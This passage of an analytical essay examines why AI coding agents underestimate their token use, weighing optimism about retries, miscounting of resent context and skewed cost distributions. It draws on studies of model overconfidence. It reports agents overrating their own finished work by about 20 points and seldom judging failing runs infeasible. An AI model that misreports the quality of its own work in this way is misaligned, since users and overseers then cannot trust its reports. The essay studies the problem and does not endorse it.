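| Output tokens | 350 | 750 | 47% |
| Fresh tokens | 2,550 | 3,550 | 72% |

An agent that expected the run to go smoothly would estimate less than half the input tokens actually used, even if it counted the tokens in its plan perfectly. Retries use many tokens because they come late, when the context is longest. The fifth round sends 3,500 input tokens, compared with 1,000 in the first.

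Leaving out retries lowers every kind of token count, so it could explain the low estimates in both token studies, whereas a mistake about re-sent text could not.

### Who calls it optimism

*BAGEN* calls the low estimates "systematic optimism", but it counts any estimate below the actual amount as optimistic, so the label describes the direction of the error and not its cause. One hypothesis it tests is that models have an "optimistic prior", which it defines as a general bias to underestimate the remaining budget. Counting low estimates can confirm that this bias exists, but it can't show whether the bias comes from underestimating how much will go wrong or from miscounting tokens.

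Bai and colleagues say only that models underestimate their token use, which they attribute to the difficulty of anticipating how tokens build up over a long run. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *DigDig* (2026), Jiaxin Pei, who worked on both studies, describes a lack of ability rather than optimism, saying that agents are not capable of predicting their own token costs.

Neither token study compares its findings to the planning fallacy. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko make the comparison for running time, but they describe their agents' forecasts as the reverse of the fallacy. The evidence suggests the full analogy, but it remains a hypothesis that none of these researchers has argued for.

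### Retries and repeated work

Agents do a lot of work that a plan would leave out if it assumed everything would go smoothly. They use more tokens on problems they fail to solve, and Bai and colleagues think this is probably because models can't reliably tell when a problem is beyond them, so they keep exploring, retrying and rereading files.

They also ranked each model's four runs at a problem by the number of tokens used. The runs that used more tokens had many more repeated views and edits of the same file. Success rates rose slightly from the run with the fewest tokens to the next and then levelled off, so the extra work mostly didn't help. The problem's difficulty can't explain the difference between the runs, because all four were at the same problem.

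Successful runs contain repetition too. On the problems that every model solved, about half of the file views and edits by Qwen3-Coder, Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were repeats. Across all 500 problems, Sonnet 4.5 spent a third of its rounds on editing, debugging and refining the fix, and another sixth on testing it.

This evidence shows that a plan without setbacks would underestimate the tokens needed, but not that the agents planned that way. The prompt included an instruction to consider how many debugging iterations the task was likely to need. Its worked example set aside 280,000 input tokens for debugging and 320,000 for coding, including "multiple test-run-fix cycles", which together made up nearly half of the example's total. An agent that followed the instructions would have included some retries, though it could still have allowed for too few, as people often do when they add a margin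 for delays.

The breakdown by phase that agents submitted with each estimate may already contain the data to check this. If optimism is the cause, the shortfall should be largest in debugging, coding and verification, and small in the initial reading. The paper describes the phases of Sonnet 4.5's actual runs but doesn't compare them with the estimates.

In *BAGEN*, the prompt for software tasks listed typical work to consider, such as inspecting files, making edits and "one or two repair iterations", which may have encouraged models to expect few setbacks. The runs averaged 12 rounds for Opus 4.7 and 63 for Qwen3 235B, so this hint may have been far too low for some models. The hint can't fully explain the low estimates, because estimates were also low for Sokoban and Search-R1, whose prompts had no such hint.

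### Failing runs that models still call feasible

*BAGEN* also measures whether models expect to succeed. A model gives an interval as its estimate if it judges that the run can still succeed, and answers "impossible" otherwise. In runs that eventually failed, models still gave an interval more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

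The researchers then calculated how many tokens a user would save by stopping each run the first time the model answered "impossible". The table shows the saving as a share of all tokens used in failed runs.

| Model | Search-R1 | Sokoban | SWE-bench | Warehouse | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 90.9% | 64.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.5% | 10.8% | 29.1% | 41.9% | 28.2% |
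| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 27.9% | 45.2% | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 48.0% | 50.7% | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.4% | 12.8% | 7.0% | 85.4% | 38.8% |

The paper's main result is a saving of 28% to 64%, in exchange for a drop of 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points in the success rate. Warehouse, the one environment without a token budget, raises the saving a lot. Warehouse also produced 545 of the 562 false alarms, in which a model answered "impossible" on a run that would have succeeded.

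In the other three environments, models almost never gave up too early, but they often failed to give up at all. In 81 of the 125 failed SWE-bench runs, the model never answered "impossible" when the researchers asked. Qwen3 235B failed 119 of its 128 Sokoban puzzles and never answered "impossible" on 86 of them. If models were as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic, they should have given up too early more often.

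It is less clear that these errors are about token use. Calling a task "feasible" means judging both that the agent can solve it and that the budget is enough. The paper describes failed runs as those that ran out of budget, but the number it lists for each model matches the number of unsolved tasks. Some of these runs probably ended with a wrong answer and budget to spare. Opus 4.7, for example, averaged fewer than two rounds on Search-R1 and still got 31 of 128 questions wrong. A model that fails to detect that its answer is wrong may still have estimated the tokens needed to produce it quite well.

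*BAGEN* also reports that weaker models were more optimistic, and attributes this to overconfidence. Qwen fits the claim, since it had the lowest success rate in all three token environments and was among the most optimistic. Gemini fits it less well, because it was also among the most optimistic but solved as many software problems as Sonnet and more than GPT-5.2 Instant.

Qwen's result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that its estimate didn't account for how inefficiently it works. It took about five times as many rounds as Opus on the software problems, so if both models had estimated the tokens needed for a typical run, Qwen's estimate would have fallen much further short even if it was no more optimistic than Opus.

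### Overconfidence about success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models directly how likely they were to succeed. In the first experiment, each model estimated its probability of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks and separately attempted them. Every model overestimated its success rate. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama models showed no such trend.

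They then gave ten models 499 of the SWE-bench Verified problems, with up to 70 tool calls for each, and asked for a new probability after every call. All ten were overconfident. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident as it worked, and every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident. The Sonnet models quickly gained confidence on problems they went on to solve, but also gained it, more slowly, on the ones they failed.

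This is the closest match to the token study. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 were tested in both, on almost the same set of problems, although with different agent programs. These two models therefore overestimated their chances of success and underestimated the tokens they would need on the same kind of work.

Models also seem to act in line with the probabilities they state. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models paid tasks with a penalty for failure, and the models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their stated probabilities. This makes it less likely that the overconfidence is only a polite way of answering.

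*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder problems from the SWE-bench Pro test set. One agent attempted each problem, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The table shows average estimates at three points during the run and after it, when the second agent saw the finished fix.

| Model | Actual success | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After the run |
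|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Gemini's estimates before the run averaged 99%, so they could differ very little between easy and hard problems. During the run, all three models became less confident, and Opus 4.5 ended up slightly too pessimistic. But confidence fell about as much on the problems they solved as on the ones they failed, so the drop was of little use for deciding when to stop.

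The reasons agents gave for their estimates can sound like a plan in which everything goes smoothly. In the paper's opening example, an agent estimated a 72% chance of success because the issue was clear, the error message pointed straight to the problem and the fix followed existing patterns in the code. The fix failed. Telling agents to look for bugs before they judged a finished fix reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

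The planning fallacy should be stronger for one's own work than for someone else's, but the evidence for this in models is mixed. GPT-5.2 Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than those from other companies' models, but Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. Both models were overconfident about their own fixes and each other's. Kaddour and colleagues conclude that favouring one's own work can't explain the main result.

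### How agents scored their finished work

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to rebuild a program from its compiled version and documentation, then score their own work. Hidden tests gave each result a true score from 0 to 100. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and their self-scores had little relation to their true scores on individual programs. In a later experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes by giving a score in the mid-90s to work that earned less than 50. Opus 5, however, usually scored itself more than 10 points too low.

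Opus 5 may not be more modest than the others. Its true scores averaged 96.8, so it had almost no room to overrate itself. The true scores of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 averaged 65.1 and 60.5, which puts their average self-scores at about 85 and 80. Opus 5 gave itself 86 on two programs that earned 99.5 and 96.7. If agents tend to give themselves a score in the 80s regardless of quality, they will overrate weak work and underrate excellent work. This compression would make them overconfident wherever the tasks are hard.

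How well models judge their own work can also depend on the type of task. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), two coding agents judged their work well when they had to build a predictive model, but too favourably when they had to build a generative one.

### From confidence to cost

Overconfidence about success doesn't by itself produce a low token estimate. An agent that puts its chance of fixing a bug at 95% could estimate either three rounds or thirty for the fix. An agent that predicts failure could also give a low estimate, because it plans to give up early.

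Suppose an agent succeeds with probability p, and that a run uses S tokens on average when it succeeds and F when it fails. Its expected token use is then

p × S + (1 − p) × F

If the agent knows S and F but believes its chance of success is q instead of p, its estimate will be too low by

(q − p) × (F − S)

The shortfall therefore depends on how many more tokens a model uses when it fails than when it succeeds. A rough guide is the gap in token use between the problems that all models failed and those that all models solved, though the failed problems may differ in other ways. For Kimi K2, the gap is 2 million tokens, so overestimating its chance of success by 40 percentage points would lower its average estimate by 800,000 tokens. For GPT-5, the gap is less than half a million, so the same error would lower its average estimate by less than 200,000. Overconfidence about success could thus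 explain a large shortfall for Kimi K2 but only a modest one for GPT-5, and both models' estimates were mostly too low.

Optimism could explain more than this only if agents also underestimated S, by expecting their successes to go more smoothly than they do. None of the confidence studies measured whether they do.

One experiment recorded agents' time forecasts and self-scores for the same runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast how long the programs described above would take before starting on them. Both overrated their results, but neither underestimated the time on average. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes and took 17.5. An agent that expected too few problems should have forecast too little time, unless it also greatly overestimated how long each step takes. That is possible, since an agent may not know how fast it works, so the result is evidence against optimism but doesn't rule it out.

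A better test would use tokens and compare how far models underestimate on solved and failed tasks. Bai and colleagues have estimates and outcomes for the same 500 problems but don't report this comparison. Ouyang and colleagues collected estimates at four points in a run, so their data would also show whether estimates rise after a setback. Researchers could also ask agents to list what could go wrong before they estimate, as a counterpart to the instruction to look for bugs. If agents normally overlook setbacks, this should raise their token estimates.

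Agents could underestimate failed tasks by a larger margin without being optimistic. Failed tasks tend to use more tokens, so even an agent that gave the same estimate for every task would fall further short on them. The most informative runs are those where the first fix worked and the tests passed, because a plan that assumed no setbacks would have been correct. If estimates are about right on those runs, retries could explain the shortfall elsewhere. If they are still too low, the agent must have made some other error, such as miscounting tokens.

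## The case that models overlook text sent again on every round

An agent could predict every failed test and still underestimate its input tokens, because the program running it resends the whole history on every call. If the agent counts a file once but the program sends it on thirty calls, the estimate will leave out 29 of the 30 copies.

People make this mistake too. In *The "context tax" that surprised me when building small AI agents*, a post on the freeCodeCamp forum, a developer recalls assuming at first that an agent's cost was roughly the tokens in the prompt plus those in the answer. In fact, the largest part of the cost was the conversation, which the program sent again on every turn.

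### How input grows with the number of rounds

Suppose the first call sends c tokens and each round adds d tokens to the history, counting both the model's reply and the tool's result. The second call sends c + d tokens, the third sends c + 2d, and the nth sends c + (n − 1)d. Over n rounds, the calls add up to

total input = nc + dn(n − 1)/2

The first term counts the opening prompt, which is sent n times. The second counts everything added later. Text from round 1 is sent on n − 1 further calls, text from round 2 on n − 2, and so on. The last call contains all the distinct text, which amounts to only c + (n − 1)d.

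The table uses an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 more per round. It compares the true input with the estimates of two imaginary forecasters.

| | 30 rounds | 60 rounds | Compression exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True input | 1,170,000 | 4,140,000 | |
| Counts distinct text only | 68,000 | 128,000 | 0.50 |
| Counts resending but expects half the rounds | 360,000 | 1,170,000 | 0.93 |

The first forecaster has the exact number of rounds, yet its estimates are 17 times too low for the shorter run and 32 times too low for the longer one. The exponent is close to one half because doubling the rounds multiplies the true input by about 3.5 but the distinct text by only 1.9, which is roughly the square root of 3.5. In long runs, total input grows with the square of the number of rounds, while distinct text grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

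The second forecaster accounts for resent text but is too optimistic about how much work the task will take. Its estimates are low by a factor of about 3.3 for the shorter run and 3.5 for the longer one, so a user could correct most of the error with a single multiplier. The narrow range of input estimates in Bai and colleagues' study looks more like the first forecaster's.

Counting distinct text compresses the estimates only when tasks differ mainly in their number of rounds. If each round added 4,000 tokens instead of 2,000, a thirty-round run would send 2,040,000 tokens, of which 126,000 would be distinct. Both figures would rise by similar proportions, so the estimate would still be far too low but not compressed. The number of rounds probably did vary a lot in the token study, since the runs that used more tokens had many more repeated file views and edits.

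Bai and colleagues attribute the high cost of agents to "exponential growth" in input tokens. Exponential growth would mean that each round multiplies the context by a fixed factor. If each round instead adds about the same amount of text, total input grows quadratically with the number of rounds, so doubling the rounds multiplies it by no more than about four.

The quadratic formula closely fits one real run. Ouyang and colleagues report a run in which GPT-5.4 repaired a bug in 21 calls, using 109,011 tokens through call 12 and 243,371 by the end. With c = 6,000 and d = 560, the formula reproduces both figures to within 0.1%. The same values give 148,800 tokens after call 15, when the actual count was 151,042. These counts include output, but output makes up only about 1% of this model's tokens on such problems. The formula gives about 17,200 tokens for the last call, so an agent that counted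 only distinct text would have underestimated the total by a factor of 14.

The formula assumes that nothing is removed from the history. *AGENTCOST03-BP02 Cost optimize through intelligent compression and pruning of context windows*, from Amazon Web Services, advises developers to summarise older turns and remove duplicates and irrelevant tool results, so that the context doesn't keep growing with the session. If a program holds the context near a fixed length, total input grows only in proportion to the number of rounds. Counting distinct text would still give estimates that are too low, but they would be much less compressed. Bai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both kept the full history.

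### Where the tokens go

Bai and colleagues divided Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases and broke down the tokens in each phase by type: output, uncached input, input written to the cache, and input read from it. Cache reads, which are resent text, were by far the largest type in every phase.

Cached tokens also cost the most money in every phase, even though the researchers put the price of an output token at roughly 80 times that of a cached one. Output was relatively high only during setup, when the agent does much of its planning.

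The table shows each phase's share of Sonnet 4.5's rounds. The last column applies those shares to the thirty-round example, assuming the phases run in sequence.

| Phase | Main work | Share of rounds | Share of input in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Planning and reproducing the bug | 10% | 3% |
| Explore | Searching and reading code | 30% | 18% |
| Fix | Editing and debugging | 34% | 37% |
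| Validate | Testing | 17% | 25% |
| Closeout | Final checks, cleanup and summary | 10% | 17% |

In the example, setup and closeout each take three rounds, but setup sends only 36,000 input tokens while closeout sends 198,000. Closeout is a quick tidy-up, so an agent that estimated its tokens from the amount of work involved would guess too low.

In the real runs, Bai and colleagues found that fixing and exploring cost the most, whereas the example has more input in validation than in exploration. The difference may arise because agents open many files while exploring and so add more text. Text that enters the history early is also sent on more calls, so a count of distinct text would fall even further short of the total input.

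Bai and colleagues also traced the cost of one 31-round run. The cost of cache reads rose steadily, while sudden jumps in cost came from rounds in which the agent opened new files, ran tests or wrote a long script. An agent predicting the job's cost in advance might account for those events but overlook the steady cost of cache reads.

Resent text can make up most of the input even in a short run. In another record from Ouyang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B answered a question about a long document. The first call sent 129,714 tokens and produced the answer, but the model failed to save it because the answer file already existed. The model made five more calls to replace the file, prepare the submission and check it. The run used 785,146 input tokens, although no call sent more than 132,209. Almost five-sixths of the input was text that the program had sent before.

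An agent therefore has to predict both how long the context will be and how many calls will send it, and Ouyang and colleagues derive how errors in the two predictions combine. Suppose the second half of a run has 20 calls and starts with a context of 40,000 tokens. If the context grows no further, those calls will send 800,000 tokens in total. An agent that expects 10 calls and a context of 30,000 tokens will predict 300,000. Its predictions are 50% too low for calls and 25% too low for context, but about 62% too low for the total.

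### Do agents count this way?

The idea that models overlook re-sent text is still a hypothesis, because none of the token studies examined how models arrived at their input figures. In two of the studies, by Bai and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, agents submitted separate estimates for each phase. Those estimates would help to show how the models arrived at their figures, but neither group published them.

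Bai and colleagues used a prompt that made this mistake easy. They asked the agent to estimate all tokens sent to the model, but the activities they listed for it to count were exploring and reading files, analysis and debugging, implementation, and testing. They didn't remind it that the history is sent again on each call, so an agent could work through the list by adding up the text it expected to read.

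The human-written worked example in the prompt seems to contain the same mistake. Its reading phase includes a file of about 2,000 tokens, at least eight files of about 15,000 each and tests of about 8,000, which add up to at least 130,000 tokens of distinct text. Yet its estimates for input tokens are only 65,000 for all of verification and 5,000 for the final review. If the program carried the full history forward, a single call in either phase would send more than 130,000.

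The example counts some text more than once, since it allows 450,000 tokens for the reading phase, but its last two phases seem to count only new text. A model that copied this pattern would give its late phases far too little input. The example can't be the whole reason for the low estimates, because Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 underestimated input even more without it.

A correlation between estimated and actual input tokens doesn't show whether a model counted the text sent again on every round. Bai and colleagues suggest that Kimi K2 may be more sensitive to the growth of the context, because its input estimates had the highest correlation. But a count that includes each piece of text only once also rises with the number of rounds, so it can correlate well with total input while missing nearly all of it.

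The agents' individual answers would be more informative, and two checks would need no new runs. One is to compare each input estimate with the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call. When the program keeps the full history, all the distinct text must fit in that window, so an estimate well above it would suggest that the agent had allowed for some resending. The other is to compare the estimates for different phases, since an agent that counts re-sent text should expect more input per round late in the run than early on.

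### Evidence that it is not the whole cause

Output tokens count as output only once, when the model generates them. If the agents' only mistake had been to overlook resent text, their output estimates should have been about right. But those estimates were also too low on the problems that used more tokens.

An agent that expected too few rounds would underestimate both output and input, but input by more. If it expected half the true number of rounds, it would predict half the output, but only 31% of the input in the thirty-round example and 28% in the sixty-round one. A larger underestimate for input therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent forgot about resent text, because an agent that accounted for resending could make the same error by expecting too few rounds.

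The size of the gap could help separate the two mistakes. If an agent underestimates only the number of rounds, by a factor of k, its output estimate will be low by a factor of k and its input estimate by at most k² in runs like these. If output is low by a factor of 2 and input by a factor of 3.5, the agent may simply have expected too few rounds. If input is instead low by a factor of 17, the agent must have made another error too. Bai and colleagues don't report these ratios.

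*BAGEN* provides more direct evidence, because its low estimates counted only fresh tokens, which exclude resent text. Its prompts for Sokoban and Search-R1 also explained how to calculate the total, with an example in which the agent should add up the input and output of every remaining round. The agents only had to estimate how many rounds remained and how much new text each would add, and they still tended to guess low.

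The idea that models overlook resent text therefore helps explain why their input estimates are so low on long tasks and rise so little as the tasks get longer. It is less useful for explaining why their estimates are low at all.

Ouyang and colleagues came closer to testing this, though not on purpose. In their prompt, they told agents to "Account for retained content each time it is submitted." They explained that a tool result from early in a run may appear in several later requests, and that extra investigation both adds calls and lengthens the context. They also asked agents to estimate the number of calls in each phase.

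On the software problems, GPT-5.4's estimates missed by 32% of mean token use and Qwen3.8-27B's by 36%, so both were at most about a third too low on average. An agent that counted each piece of text only once would have been more than 90% too low on the 21-call repair, and probably on most runs of that length.

GPT-5.4 did even better on a set of questions about long documents, where its average error was 4.2%, or 32,700 tokens. That is surprisingly accurate, since one extra call changes the total by roughly 130,000 tokens. A typical run sent its document five or six times, so the model could not have been counting each document only once, even if the true error were several times larger.

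Models can therefore allow for re-sent text, at least when the prompt explains it. How much the explanation helped is unclear, because Ouyang and colleagues had no comparison group without it. They also used mostly newer models and much shorter runs than Bai and colleagues did.

Models clearly make errors besides overlooking resent text. Partway through the software runs, GPT-5.4 had the token count for each finished call, but its estimates of remaining use were still off by 44% of the mean remaining amount. Since those counts showed the size of the context, much of that error probably came from uncertainty about how many calls remained.

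### Asking for each part separately

Researchers could test this directly by asking agents for separate estimates of the number of rounds, the tokens added per round and the total input. They could then compare each estimate with the actual run, and compare the estimated total with the total the formula gives using the agent's own figures for rounds and tokens per round. The table shows how different mistakes would appear in the thirty-round example, where the correct answers are 30 rounds, 2,000 tokens added per round and 1,170,000 input tokens in total.

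| Rounds | Tokens added per round | Total input | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2,000 | 68,000 | Counts distinct text only |
| 15 | 2,000 | 360,000 | Expects too few rounds |
| 30 | 1,000 | 735,000 | Expects too little new text |
| 15 | 2,000 | 38,000 | Expects too few rounds and counts distinct text only |

Asking for the parts first might change the total, because an agent that has just written down 30 rounds may then multiply by 30. Some agents should therefore give the total first and others the parts first. If the totals are much higher when the parts come first, the models can account for resent text but usually don't.

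Researchers could begin with a less expensive test that involves no forecasting. They would describe a finished run, including its opening prompt, its number of rounds and the tokens added in each, and ask the model for the total input. If the model answered 68,000 for the thirty-round example, it would have overlooked the text sent again on every round. If it correctly answered 1,170,000, researchers could then give it the true number of rounds for a real task and ask it to estimate the input. If its estimates were still far too low, it would be either failing to count the resent text or underestimating the new text in each round.

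## The case that weak information and skewed costs produce the pattern

Part of the pattern would appear even if agents made no mistakes from optimism or miscounting. Token use is hard to predict, so even good estimates bunch together. A few runs also use far more tokens than the rest, so an honest estimate can fall below most of those larger runs.

### Why good estimates bunch together

Suppose an agent can tell only whether a bug looks small or large. Fixing a bug that looks small takes 100,000, 400,000 or 700,000 tokens, and fixing one that looks large takes 300,000, 600,000 or 900,000, with each amount equally likely within its group. If the agent knows the two averages, its best estimate is 400,000 for every small-looking bug and 600,000 for every large-looking one.

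| Actual tokens | Looks | Estimate | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Small | 400,000 | 4.0 |
| 300,000 | Large | 600,000 | 2.0 |
| 400,000 | Small | 400,000 | 1.0 |
| 600,000 | Large | 600,000 | 1.0 |
| 700,000 | Small | 400,000 | 0.57 |
| 900,000 | Large | 600,000 | 0.67 |

The estimates and the actual figures both add up to 3 million tokens, so the agent is right on average. It still overestimates the two bugs that used the fewest tokens and underestimates the two that used the most.

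The size of this effect depends only on the correlation. Call the estimate F and the actual cost Y, and let F be the average cost of all tasks that look alike to the agent. The error Y − F then averages zero at every value of F, so it is uncorrelated with F, and the covariance of F and Y equals the variance of F. If estimates are plotted against actual costs, the fitted line has the slope

slope = cov(F, Y) / var(Y) = var(F) / var(Y)

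Writing sd for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, the correlation is

r = cov(F, Y) / (sd(F) × sd(Y)) = sd(F) / sd(Y)

The slope is therefore r². For the six bugs, r is 0.38 and the slope is 0.14. The highest correlation that Bai and colleagues found was 0.39, which would give the best unbiased forecast a slope of about 0.15.

With that slope, a task that uses four times the average number of tokens would get an estimate of about 1.45 times the average, or 36% of what it actually uses. A task that uses a quarter of the average would get an estimate about three and a half times too high. The same derivation works for logarithms, where the slope is the compression exponent. A good forecaster with little information should therefore produce an exponent far below 1.

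### Sorting by estimate or by outcome

Of the six bugs, those the agent estimated at 400,000 tokens took an average of 400,000, and those it estimated at 600,000 took an average of 600,000. The estimates look compressed only because the table sorts the bugs by the tokens they actually took.

Statisticians know this problem from weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two sets of forecasts. The first used everything knowable in advance, and the second added a large constant to each forecast in the first. The exaggerated forecasts had an average error about four times as large over all outcomes, but a smaller one on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.16 against 1.35). The ideal forecasts looked too low on those high outcomes because, on average, they covered only a third of the distance from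 the mean to the outcome, which is r² in that simulation.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a grocery item that sells zero times in a day. Any forecast above zero was too high, however sensible it was. Tichy recommends grouping cases by forecast and comparing each group's average outcome with its forecast.

The choice of which variable to predict from the other can reverse a conclusion. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) analyses about 10,000 estimates from a software company. Tasks that developers estimated at one hour took 1.36 hours on average, while those estimated at 100 hours took 63. On logarithmic scales, actual time rose with the estimate at a slope of 0.87, so the developers seem to have exaggerated the differences between tasks. But the two possible slopes multiply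 to r², which was just over 0.70. Predicting the estimates from the actual times would therefore give a slope of about 0.8, and the same developers would seem to have understated the differences.

Research on larger projects has the same problem. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, found that percentage overruns grew with project size when studies measured size by actual cost, but shrank or stayed the same when studies measured it by estimated cost. They conclude that these studies are not reliable evidence of a size-related bias. They consider controlled experiments more robust. Those experiments do suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, but they cover only small tasks.

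Bai and colleagues observe that input estimates stay in a narrow range while actual use grows into the millions, but this comparison sorts tasks by the tokens they actually used. Weak information would produce this flat pattern even if the agents counted re-sent text correctly. A fairer test would average the actual use across all tasks that a model estimated at around 500,000 tokens. An average near 500,000 would mean no bias at that level, while an average of 2 million would mean a real shortfall.

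Sorting can't explain why most points fell below the diagonal, though, because the number of underestimates is the same in any order. Of the six bug estimates, two are too high, two are too low and two are exact. Weak information explains the compression but not the overall tendency to underestimate.

### The most likely cost is below most costs

The tendency to underestimate could come from skew in token use. A run can use many times the usual number of tokens but never fewer than zero, so the distribution of token counts has a long tail on the high side. In a skewed distribution, the most likely value, the median and the mean differ.

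In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen illustrate this with 1,000 drives to work. The most common time is 30 minutes, the median is about 37 and the mean is 40. Only about 30% of the drives take 30 minutes or less. Yet someone who wants to be almost exactly right could reasonably predict 30 minutes, because that is within five minutes of the actual time on 36% of drives, compared with 27% for the mean.

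A lognormal distribution is a convenient model for such costs. It means that the logarithm of the cost follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation is called the spread here. If the spread is s, then

mean ÷ median = e^(s²/2)

most likely value ÷ median = e^(−s²)

With a spread of 0.7, about two-thirds of runs use between half and twice the median number of tokens. The table compares this case with a smaller and a larger spread.

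| Spread | Most likely ÷ median | Mean ÷ median | Runs above the most likely cost | Runs above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 63% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 1.28 | 76% | 36% |
| 1.2 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 88% | 27% |

At a spread of 0.7, an agent that correctly predicted the most likely token count would be too low on 76% of runs, while one that correctly predicted the mean would be too high on 64%, even though neither had misjudged the task. The best unbiased forecast from the r² derivation is a mean, so skew would put most of its points above the diagonal, whereas Bai and colleagues found most points below it.

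The difference matters more for a total bill. At this spread, the most likely cost is only 48% of the mean, so a user who added up such estimates over many tasks would pay about twice the forecast. Even median estimates add up to too little. *Why software projects take longer than you think* (Bernhardsson, 2019) examined one set of software projects in which the median ratio of actual to estimated time was exactly 1 but the mean ratio was 1.81. *Time Predictions* cites a study of 4,000 software projects with a median overrun of around zero and a mean overrun of 107%.

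### How uncertain the cost of a task is

Skew could explain more of the underestimate the more uncertain the agent is about the cost. Part of that uncertainty comes from chance variation between runs. Bai and colleagues found a roughly twofold gap between the most and least expensive of four runs at a problem, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.33 in the natural log of cost. Chance alone would therefore put the most likely cost only about 10% below the median.

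Some problems vary much more. In the most extreme case, one run used 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same problem, which a spread of 0.33 would practically never produce. Bai and colleagues also found that problems that used more tokens varied more from run to run. Bernhardsson saw something similar in human projects and modelled it by giving each project its own spread. In that model, one task in a hundred takes more than 32 times as long as estimated.

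But chance doesn't explain the weak correlations well. Bai and colleagues compared estimates with the average of four runs, and at a spread of 0.33 that average is typically within about 17% of the problem's long-run average. Problems differed by as much as 7 million tokens, so a forecaster who knew each problem's long-run average should have had a correlation close to 1, unless a few erratic problems dominated the result. Most of the error must come from information about the problem that agents lack or fail to use.

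A problem's apparent difficulty doesn't help much in predicting its token use. Bai and colleagues found a Kendall coefficient of 0.32 between the experts' time ratings and token use, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Of the problems rated at over an hour, 11.1% used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes. The experts were judging human time, so better predictors of tokens may exist, but an agent that relied on how hard a bug looked would have had little information about how many tokens it would need.

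The agent's total uncertainty combines chance with ignorance of the problem, so it must be larger than 0.33. A spread of 0.7 is illustrative, not measured. Ouyang and colleagues reported errors of 32% of mean token use for GPT-5.4 on software problems, which suggests a smaller spread for shorter runs. If those estimates were good medians and token use were lognormal, the spread would be about 0.4. The most likely token count would then be about 85% of the median, and about two-thirds of runs would exceed that count.

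### Which figure an estimate stands for

Bai and colleagues didn't specify whether agents should estimate the mean, the median or the most likely number of tokens. Nobody has tested which one models give when the prompt doesn't specify one.

People asked for an estimate often mean something below the median. Jørgensen, in *The world is skewed*, reports a survey in which software professionals estimated the work hours for four systems and then chose the description closest to what they had meant:

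| Meaning of the estimate | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Hours needed if there are almost no problems, or no major ones | 37% |
| Most likely hours | 27% |
| Hours they were as likely to exceed as not | 5% |
| Hours they were unlikely to exceed | 9% |
| Gut feeling, don't know or other | 22% |

None of the options described the mean. The professionals chose their answers after estimating, so some may have been rationalising. Jørgensen (2014), in *Communication of Software Cost Estimates*, found similar variety in studies of 42 companies and 423 developers, who often didn't say what their estimates meant.

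Not everyone aims for the most likely value. At the company that Jones and Cullum studied, tasks estimated at one hour took a median of one hour, so these estimates were in effect medians. Developers there compared their estimates with the results every week and faced annoyed clients when tasks overran. Cullum, who ran the company, says roughly 30% of the estimates were too low.

An agent that built its total from smaller parts could fall further short. Bai and colleagues asked for a breakdown by phase and gave a worked example with seven phases. Suppose each phase has the same median token count and a spread of 0.7, and the phases vary independently. The sum of the seven most likely counts would then be too low on about 99% of tasks, because at least one phase would probably run long. If the phases all ran long or short together, the sum would still be too low on 76% of tasks. Halkjelsvik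 and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, found that experienced professionals add up estimates in this way even when the result doesn't mean what they think it does. It isn't clear whether the agents added up the phases or chose a total and divided it.

Skew could also affect the intervals in *BAGEN*, where the prompt asked for the tightest interval that would contain the true value. On a skewed distribution, that interval sits around the most likely value and leaves out more of the upper tail. With a spread of 0.7, the tightest interval that contains half of all runs extends from 0.34 to 1.11 times the median. About 44% of runs lie above it and 6% below, so even a forecaster who knew the distribution exactly would give an interval that was too low about seven times as often as one that was too high. The fact that the models' intervals are more often too low is therefore weaker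 evidence of optimism than it seems.

### Where this account meets optimism

Forecasting the most likely outcome can itself be a way of taking the inside view. In the earlier example of ten possible delays to a building, the chance of no delay at all is about 60%, so the most likely outcome is that everything goes to plan. A forecaster who knew all the risks but reported the most likely date would give the same answer as one who had never thought of them.

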